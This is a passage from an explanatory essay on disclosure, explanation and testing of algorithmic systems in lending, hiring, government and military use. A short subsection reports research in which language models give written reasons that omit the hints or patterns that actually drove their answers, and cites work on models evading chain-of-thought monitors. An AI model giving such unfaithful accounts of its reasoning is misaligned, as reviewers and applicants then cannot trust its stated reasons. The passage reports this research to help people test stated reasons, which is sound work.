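*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes a better form of documentation, a short document that states what a model is for and breaks down its performance by group and by conditions of use. A card with a row for seasonal workers would have shown the lender the problem at once. But the developer chooses the rows, and a buyer who sees results for age, sex and region may not think to ask about occupation.

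Many products that lenders buy run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, their models and how the models are used. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

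Scores fell partly because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the bar for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Some developers also disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

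For a buyer, the most serious gap in disclosure probably concerns test results. Developers publish many of these, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the test questions may do much worse on a lender's own files. The three companies that scored highest for disclosure all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before buying. A high score doesn't show that a model is good, because a company can earn one by describing a poor model thoroughly.

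### What regulators and researchers found in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that use such tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

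For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as job seekers would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The definition depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Outsiders cannot check an employer's claim about that weight, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

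The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools treat groups fairly or that employers with lower ratios chose not to publish them. Those employers had good reason not to publish, since Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost much more than the theoretical maximum fine, which they put at $547,500 a year. The audits may also differ in quality. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

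A regulator can miss potential problems in companies' disclosures. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

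Both teams had the same documents, so the large gap between their findings suggests that much of the problem was how the department reviewed them, even if some of the 17 turn out not to be violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

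Colorado could have the same difficulty. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before any enforcement action. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would have to cover lending, hiring, housing, insurance and several other fields. But the act requires companies to keep relevant records for three years, so an investigator who knows what to ask for may learn far more than any applicant could.

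Businesses think the state is asking too much too soon. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least a year to prepare after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that the phrase is undefined and the offer is not binding. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules in the same consultation. Crenshaw is right to object to the missing definition, which also leaves applicants unsure of their protection. A lender that never tested its income model has probably not committed an intentional violation, even if the model led it to refuse many fruit pickers.

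### Public registers of government systems

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use themselves. In Britain, a record in the central register describes a tool's purpose, how it works and how it affects decisions about people. The scheme began in 2022 and became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Departments had therefore published only about six in the first two years or so. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125. Voluntary disclosure produced very few records, and the requirement seems to have caused most of the increase, although it took a while to have an effect.

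A register lets a journalist, a charity or an MP learn that a tool exists and decide whether to investigate. It rarely contains enough information to judge whether the tool works. It also depends on officials to report the tools they have. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised this weakness in New York City's arrangements. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect either more use of algorithms or more honest reporting.

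Britain's Government Digital Service says in *Working in the open* that it has examined how far the records increase public understanding of the government's tools and trust in them. It is sensible to aim for understanding, but trust is a stranger goal because an honest record of a bad tool should reduce it.

### How people respond to disclosure

Disclosure can also worsen the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested an answer. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their average suggestion was about $16. It rose to about $20 when they secretly earned more for high estimates, and to about $24 when they had to disclose this conflict of interest.

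The volunteers estimating the contents of a jar discounted the advice when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest, but by too little, and they earned less than if they had not known. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. A salesperson who discloses a commission could have a similar effect on a head of lending, although a bank has more time and better advice than the volunteers had.

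The advisers in that experiment could not turn down the conflicting payment. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to refuse. This suggests that disclosure works better when people can remove what they would be ashamed to reveal. A developer who has to publish a model's error rate for seasonal workers can improve the model first. Applicants then benefit without reading the disclosure, which may be the best argument for publishing technical details that few people will understand.

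More information about a model does not always help people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), volunteers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting it when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to take in. Professional valuers might have done better. For everyone else, a prominent warning that the apartment is unusual would probably be more useful than the model's formula.

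Companies have their own reason not to disclose their use of AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who did not. A lender that discloses this voluntarily may therefore lose customers to a rival that uses the same software without telling them. A legal duty to disclose reduces this disadvantage because it applies to both lenders.

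### What armed forces can disclose, and to whom

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses under a policy dating from a 2020 executive order. The White House budget office exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the public list. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Disclosure could help opponents learn to evade target recognition. Training images can reveal what a satellite can see, and a list of the systems in one region can reveal where a force expects to fight.

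The information most dangerous to publish is often what a reviewer most needs. Suppose a model misses 1% of trucks in the open and 21% of trucks under netting, and that a tenth of the trucks in the test are under netting. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. Neither an opponent nor the public would learn much from the 3% figure. A reviewer needs the breakdown, as in the fruit-picker example, but publishing it would show an opponent that netting helps hide trucks.

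A defence ministry could disclose much else without helping an opponent. It could name the broad purposes for which it uses AI, and say who must approve a strike and whether anyone outside the programme tested each system before use. It could also publish, after a delay, the number of serious incidents. These disclosures would give legislators and journalists something to compare with later events, though they would not prove that a system works.

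A reviewer with a security clearance could see the rest, including the breakdown by terrain, the training data and the records of failures in use. A government can also keep an inventory of its AI systems without publishing it. In October 2024, the Biden administration told defence and intelligence agencies to compile yearly lists of their high-impact AI uses for the White House. A legislature's defence committee could receive the same list, with test results in a classified annex. Its members would have a harder version of the head of lending's problem, because they could not show the annex to an outside statistician and would need one with a clearance on the committee's own staff.

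## Giving reasons for an individual decision

When a lender refuses an applicant, she wants to know what counted against her and whether it was true. A model's overall error rate is of little use to her. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976.

### The adverse action notice

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or explains how to obtain them. Telling the applicant that she did not reach the passing score is not specific enough, and neither is a list of the factors that lowered her credit score.

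*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored or reviewed. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered, so "length of residence" is enough, and the bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must also come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring model and an underwriter then refuses her, the lender must give the underwriter's reasons.

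The fruit picker from the earlier example, whose income the lender's model halved, might receive a notice that gives only "income" as the reason. That would be accurate, because the decision was based on a low income figure. She would probably conclude that she earns too little and look for a cheaper home. She would see the mistake if the notice included the figure the lender used, but the rule does not require this.

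Two CFPB circulars applied the rule to complex models. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusals. Lenders often use a separate method to explain a finished model. The bureau warned that such methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation. In the 2023 circular, the bureau told lenders not to rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms when their real reasons were different or more specific.

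The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents in that withdrawal and explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

Despite the withdrawal, the regulation still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models. The official commentary also forbids a lender to tick the closest reason on the form if that was not the factor it used. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone therefore still risks breaking the law, although it now has less reason to expect the bureau to pursue the matter.

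### From a score to a list of reasons

A lender using a traditional scorecard can find the reasons for a decision fairly easily. Each characteristic earns the applicant points, and the lender lists those on which she lost the most. In many machine-learning models, one characteristic can change the effect of another, so that high debts, for instance, lower the score more when the credit history is short. The lender then has to decide how much of the combined loss to attribute to each characteristic.

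In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to explain a refusal. They first choose a comparison applicant whom the lender would approve. They then replace that person's characteristics with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. They repeat this in every possible order and average the changes for each characteristic. The average is called a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game.

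Suppose the passing score is 640, and an applicant with high debts and a short credit history scores 600. The lender compares her with a typical applicant, who has low debts, a long history and a score of 700. With her debts and his history, the model gives 660. With his debts and her history, it gives 670. Her debts therefore lower the score by 40 points if the debts are changed first (700 to 660) and by 70 if they are changed second (670 to 600), an average of 55. Her history lowers it by 30 or 60 points, an average of 45. The two averages add up to the whole gap of 100 points, and debt is the main reason.

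Now the lender compares her with a man who only just passed, with 640 points. His debts are almost as high as hers, but his history is somewhat longer. Combining her debts with his history gives a score of 620, and combining his debts with her history gives 610.

| Comparison applicant's score | Debt changes first | Debt changes second | Debt, average | History changes first | History changes second | History, average |
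|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | −40 | −70 | **−55** | −30 | −60 | **−45** |
| 640 | −20 | −10 | **−15** | −30 | −20 | **−25** |

Her short history is now the main reason, although neither she nor the model has changed. The CFPB commentary allows a lender to compare her either with applicants at or just above the passing score or with all applicants, and to look for the factors on which she fell furthest short. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons. With only two factors, the notice would list both anyway. But if the model uses 20 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison could determine whether the notice mentions her debts.

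The main reason given for a refusal probably often depends on which approved applicants the refused person is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov also knew the true risk formula, because the records were simulated. Replacing the fitted model with that formula changed the main reason for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison mattered more than the model's errors.

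In one case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random group, nearly half of whom had no overdue accounts, the overdue account was by far the largest reason. The similar group all had overdue accounts but used only 27% of their limits on average, and the applicant's credit use was the main reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

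The same case shows how a short, accurate reason can mislead. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet when the applicant was compared with the random group, the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed their simulation so that heavy users of credit were less risky if their files were newer. A notice citing "length of credit history" would be correct, but almost anyone would take it to mean that the history was too short. Lenders should at least state the direction of each factor.

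Lenders also have to choose what to compare a refused applicant with. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use someone who has the best, or nearly the best, value on every factor, and suggest that median values might be more reasonable. An applicant would benefit most from a comparison with the nearest point at which the lender would approve her, because it shows the smallest changes she needs to make. However, this comparison would differ between applicants, which could be hard to explain to customers, and some factors are much easier to change than others.

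An explanation that compares an applicant with all other applicants can be useless to someone seeking approval. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, who wants a loan for a new home and whose predicted outcome is already better than the average in the data. Comparing her with everyone mostly explains why she did well. For a person who intends to apply again, a comparison with applicants who narrowly passed seems the better default, because it explains the gap they have to close.

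### The limits of attribution

Dividing a score among characteristics requires the model to score people who may not exist. In the example above, the 660 belongs to a mixture of two applicants. Some mixtures are impossible, such as a person with one applicant's card balance, another's credit limit and a percentage of credit used that is inconsistent with those two figures. Sudjianto and Burakov avoided this by always replacing the three figures together, though they did not check whether other combinations were plausible. This also makes the reason vaguer, because an applicant given "revolving credit" as the reason cannot tell whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

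Another popular explanation method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour for applicants similar to the one being assessed. Nair and colleagues reject it for refusals because the nearest approved applicant may be too different for the formula to hold. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often gave different answers about which features mattered most, and that data scientists had no principled way of choosing between them.

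Methods for explaining how a model reads a text also disagree with each other. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), two methods and a legal expert marked different passages in a European Court of Human Rights case. A model may rely on passages that a lawyer would ignore, so the expert's disagreement does not prove the methods wrong. The disagreement between the two methods is more worrying, since both were supposed to find what the model had used. Developers can also make explanations deliberately misleading, so a gatekeeper should not rely on an explanation that only the vendor has checked.

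*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, some common attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in one characteristic would raise or lower the output. The proof applies to methods that meet two requirements: the attributions must add up to the whole difference in output, and the attributions for the sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate attributions. Shapley values meet both.

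In the lending example, suppose the applicant owes $40,000 and the typical applicant owes $10,000. The attribution of −55 for debt depends only on the model's scores at those two amounts. The model might give the same score for any debt above $15,000, in which case paying off $5,000 would gain her nothing. To find out, the lender can run the model again with a debt of $35,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests like this once someone has a definite question. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, such a test is better than any attribution.

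### Reasons written by a language model

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model for its reasons. The answer will usually be fluent and specific, but it may leave out what determined the result.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, even when A was wrong, and their justifications almost never mentioned the pattern.

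Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages for current ones may well be different.

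Written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot reach the answer without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that on hard enough tasks, models had difficulty keeping the relevant steps out of their reasoning. But deciding whether a loan file looks risky is probably not that hard. A capable model could form a judgement without working through it in writing, then produce a plausible list of reasons.

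A reviewer can test the stated reasons for a model's recommendation by changing the applicant's file. If the stated reason is high debts, the reviewer can lower the debts and see whether the recommendation changes, then restore them and remove something not among the stated reasons, such as a gap in employment. A language model's output can vary even when the input is the same, so the reviewer needs to run each version many times. The same test would work on a model that condenses intelligence reports into a recommended target, provided someone does it before the commander has to decide.

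### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and others should avoid these difficulties by using models people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that any explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would itself be a readable model and make the original unnecessary.

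Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and missed payments, the difference in accuracy is often small. The credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 records of home-equity borrowers for a competition in explaining models. With these records, Rudin's team built a readable model that was about as accurate as the unreadable ones.

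Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. This would suit a technical gatekeeper, who could ask a vendor for that comparison and be suspicious if the vendor had never made it.

The main objection to readable models is that they are sometimes less accurate. If a lender has 100,000 applicants and its readable model misjudges an extra 0.5% of them, 500 more people get the wrong decision, and most of them would presumably prefer the right decision to a clearer explanation. The accuracy gap may be larger for photographs and video, where the data are millions of individually meaningless pixels. Rudin answers that readable models can be built for these too, for example models that show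 which part of a picture resembles which part of a labelled training image. An analyst could then see that a system had called an object a truck because of its wheels, but not whether the truck belonged to the enemy.

Even with a readable model, the problem of choosing a comparison remains. In the simplest scorecard Nair and colleagues consider, the points an applicant loses on debt equal a fixed weight times the difference between her debt and the comparison applicant's. The loss therefore still depends on the choice of comparison applicant, though no longer on the order of the changes.

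A readable model may also fail to help the person who uses it. In apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a bad estimate. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Everyone saw the same apartments and price estimates, but some people also saw the formula, which in its simplest version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms.

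The formula overpriced the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Seeing the formula did harm in the first two experiments. In the third, everyone guessed the prices before learning that there was a model, and the harm disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simplest formula followed it no more closely than people who used the most complicated one without seeing it, although they would all have done better on average by accepting the estimates.

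But the experiments also give some support to Rudin's view. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could see how much weight its formula gave to bathrooms. Readable models may therefore be most useful before a system goes live, when a gatekeeper has time to look for faults.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe and Britain

European law deals with explaining individual decisions through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened this right.

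The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which declined to explain how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation from anyone, because the agency would not be responsible for the decision and the lender would not know how the score was produced. American mortgage applicants face a similar problem, since Fannie Mae does not notify them of its model's recommendations.

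The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

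This would help the fruit picker more than the American notice would. She could learn that the lender had recorded half her real income, and that it would have approved her with the correct figure. But the GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, while a US lender must give reasons for any refusal, including one made by an underwriter without automation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation makes a significant decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human takes the final step. People who believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording is fairly general, so a lender might try to satisfy it with a paragraph that would fit thousands of applicants. Courts could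 choose to follow the more demanding model in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automation by letting organisations make most significant decisions about people entirely by software, with tighter limits where the data are especially sensitive, such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if the decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". The act does not define how much involvement is meaningful, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to assess a person's characteristics or behaviour.

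Human involvement is presumably meaningful when an underwriter reopens the bank statements and sometimes overrules the model, but not when the underwriter confirms 60 recommendations an hour. The lender is the first to judge whether the involvement is meaningful, and the applicant cannot see how the underwriter reviews the case. A lender could therefore escape the safeguards by overstating how carefully its staff review each case, much as employers in New York could decide that their hiring tools fell outside the city's law. British courts may take the two EU rulings into account but do not have to follow them, since both came after Britain left the EU.

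A person harmed by a military decision has no comparable right. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and armies do not send notices to the people they have attacked or their families. Armed forces could still keep the material for an explanation, including the images, the database entries, the software version and the reasons the commander gave at the time. If a building's entry later proved to be years out of date, an investigator could correct it and rerun the system to see whether it would still have recommended the strike.

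## Testing a system before it is used

Rerunning a targeting system after a mistaken strike may reveal why it went wrong, but it is better to find the fault before the system is used. The usual method is to run the system on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that its developers did not use to build it. They have to keep these cases separate because a system can do well on familiar cases by memorising them.

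Suppose a vehicle classifier mislabels 30 of 1,000 test images. This shows only that it mislabelled 3% of those images. To expect about 3% errors next month, the tester must also assume that next month's images will resemble the test images. That assumption is often the weakest part of the argument, and counting the mistakes more carefully does not strengthen it.

### How much a perfect score proves

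A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

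The rule gives the 1% bound for the 300 clean pay slips in the earlier example. A vendor who claims that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that claim. One failure in those trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

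The bound rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the trials are independent. A drone video may contain 30,000 frames but only 20 vehicles, and a classifier that recognises a truck in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. The tester then has closer to 20 trials than 30,000, which gives a bound of about 14%.

Another assumption is that the trials come from the conditions of use. Thirty thousand clean results in a desert say little about a forest.

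The tester must also recognise failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects when a medical treatment is reported to have had none. If clerks notice only half of a document reader's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The problem is worse when the people labelling the test images make the same mistakes as the classifier, because they then record its errors as successes.

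Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without failing. If a vendor submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Gatekeepers should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

### Rare targets and false alarms

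Even an accurate error rate can mislead a commander when the targets a system looks for are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of hostile vehicles and 95% of harmless ones, and a force uses it to survey 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 95 of the hostile vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags are correct. A flagged vehicle therefore has about a 16% chance of being hostile, not the 95% a commander might assume from reading "95% accurate".

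Suppose the vendor tested the same classifier on 500 hostile and 500 harmless vehicles. It would have flagged 475 hostile and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would have been correct. Developers have good reason to balance a test set this way, because a random sample of traffic would contain few hostile vehicles to learn from. But to work out what share of flags will be correct in use, the gatekeeper then needs both error rates and an estimate of how common hostile vehicles are where the unit will operate. That estimate comes from intelligence officers and may be badly wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were hostile, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

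A classifier like this could still be useful. It cuts the number of vehicles an analyst needs to examine from 10,000 to 590, though it misses five hostile ones. The danger is in treating a flag as an identification. For 95% of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,000 harmless vehicles. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run it on about 6,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm to support that rate.

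A second classifier that is also right 95% of the time would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Both would flag about 90 hostile and 25 harmless vehicles, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, two classifiers trained on similar images probably misclassify many of the same vehicles, which would make the improvement smaller.

### Refused applicants leave no outcome

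A mortgage lender has plenty of cases to test a system on, but it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. It later finds that 665 of the approved applicants repaid and 35 defaulted. Any number of the refused applicants might have repaid, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 300 wrongful refusals. With a million applications and the same approval rate, the lender would know the default rate among approved borrowers very precisely, but wrongful refusals could still make up anywhere from 0 to 30% of all applications.

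The same gap can make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that can easily be applied to lending. One model predicts that every applicant will repay and another that none will. The lender knows the outcome for a quarter of the applicants, half of whom repaid, so each model is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about only 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the percentages are reversed. Real models are less crude, but the group whose outcomes are unknown can be very large. In the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American lending platform, Mansouri counts 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejections.

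The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the lender approved 30 of the 300 this way and 18 repaid, it could estimate that about 180 of the 300 refusals were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 230. The lender would have to absorb the other 12 defaults. With mortgages, borrowers who default may also lose their homes, and the results could take years, by which time the lender would probably be using a different model.

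Random approval is more practical for small loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo's screening cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 applicants it refused would have fallen behind, the rate across all applicants would have been only 58%. The random group probably also applied at a different time or came from a different mix of customers. Still, a lender that tested its model only on accepted borrowers would have been far too optimistic about new applicants.

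A lender can limit the cost by experimenting only with borderline cases. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) tests several versions of this approach, in which the lender approves some borderline applicants it would otherwise reject. The lender then learns whether its threshold is slightly too strict, but learns nothing about applicants the model scores far below it. If the model underestimates fruit pickers' income by half, many of them could fall into that group.

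Choosing which outcomes to recover can also reduce how many are needed. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes, and then recovered those that contributed most to uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

Credit-bureau data offer another partial remedy. A lender can check whether the people it refused borrowed elsewhere and kept up their payments. This costs little and harms nobody, but it covers only those whom another lender accepted, perhaps because that lender knew something good about them. They may also have borrowed less or paid a different interest rate. The data cannot show whether applicants whom every lender refused would have repaid, and a shared error harms those applicants most.

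Finally, lenders can try to infer the missing outcomes statistically, a practice called reject inference. Kiefer and Larson (2004) investigated its value in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption is reasonable if the lender decided only on those characteristics, but it fails if a loan officer refused people for reasons not recorded in the file, such as a worrying phone call.

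A lender can relax the assumption that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with the same profile. Suppose that half the approved applicants with a certain profile defaulted. If the odds of default among refused applicants with that profile differ by at most a factor of two, then between a third and two-thirds of them would have defaulted. Mansouri uses limits of this kind to calculate the range of risks compatible with the records. But the factor of two has to come from outside knowledge, because the records cannot confirm it.

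*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reaches a similarly discouraging conclusion about a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit and saw 169 defaults. An earlier analysis had used a sophisticated method to correct for the missing outcomes. The paper reproduces that analysis and finds that the data do not identify the quantity the method was meant to correct for.

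Kozodoi and colleagues also found that reject inference improves models only modestly, but they had more success evaluating them. They repeatedly filled in refused applicants' outcomes at random, using probabilities from an existing credit score, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in their estimate of the model's AUC to about 0.01, from about 0.12 when they tested only on accepted borrowers. The method works less well when the existing score is poor, so a lender should check it against at least a small random sample.

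### When the cases change after the test

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and those in use, can make even a large, careful test out of date. In lending, the shift often comes from changes in the economy. *The Challenger* (2025), which studies when a lender should switch to a new model, leaves out LendingClub's data from 2018 to 2020 because applications fell sharply and default rates became unstable. Excluding those years makes it easier to compare two models, but a lender that tested its model only on calmer years would not know how it performs when mistakes cost the most.

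The model itself can also cause a shift. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a cycle in which a lender publishes a model, people respond to it, and the lender sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Suppose mortgage advisers discover that a model rewards low card balances. Applicants may then borrow from relatives to clear their cards the month before they apply, which makes a low balance a less reliable sign that someone will repay. The lender's next test set will include only the applicants it accepted.

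In war, an opponent causes shifts deliberately. The classifier discussed earlier missed 1% of trucks in the open, 21% of those under netting and 3% overall. If the opponent covers nine-tenths of its trucks, the same software will miss 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 21% = 19%. A larger sample of peacetime images would not have prevented this, because the opponent chooses the conditions after the test. Sometimes the images stay the same but the right answer changes, as when a coalition partner uses the same Russian tanks as the enemy.

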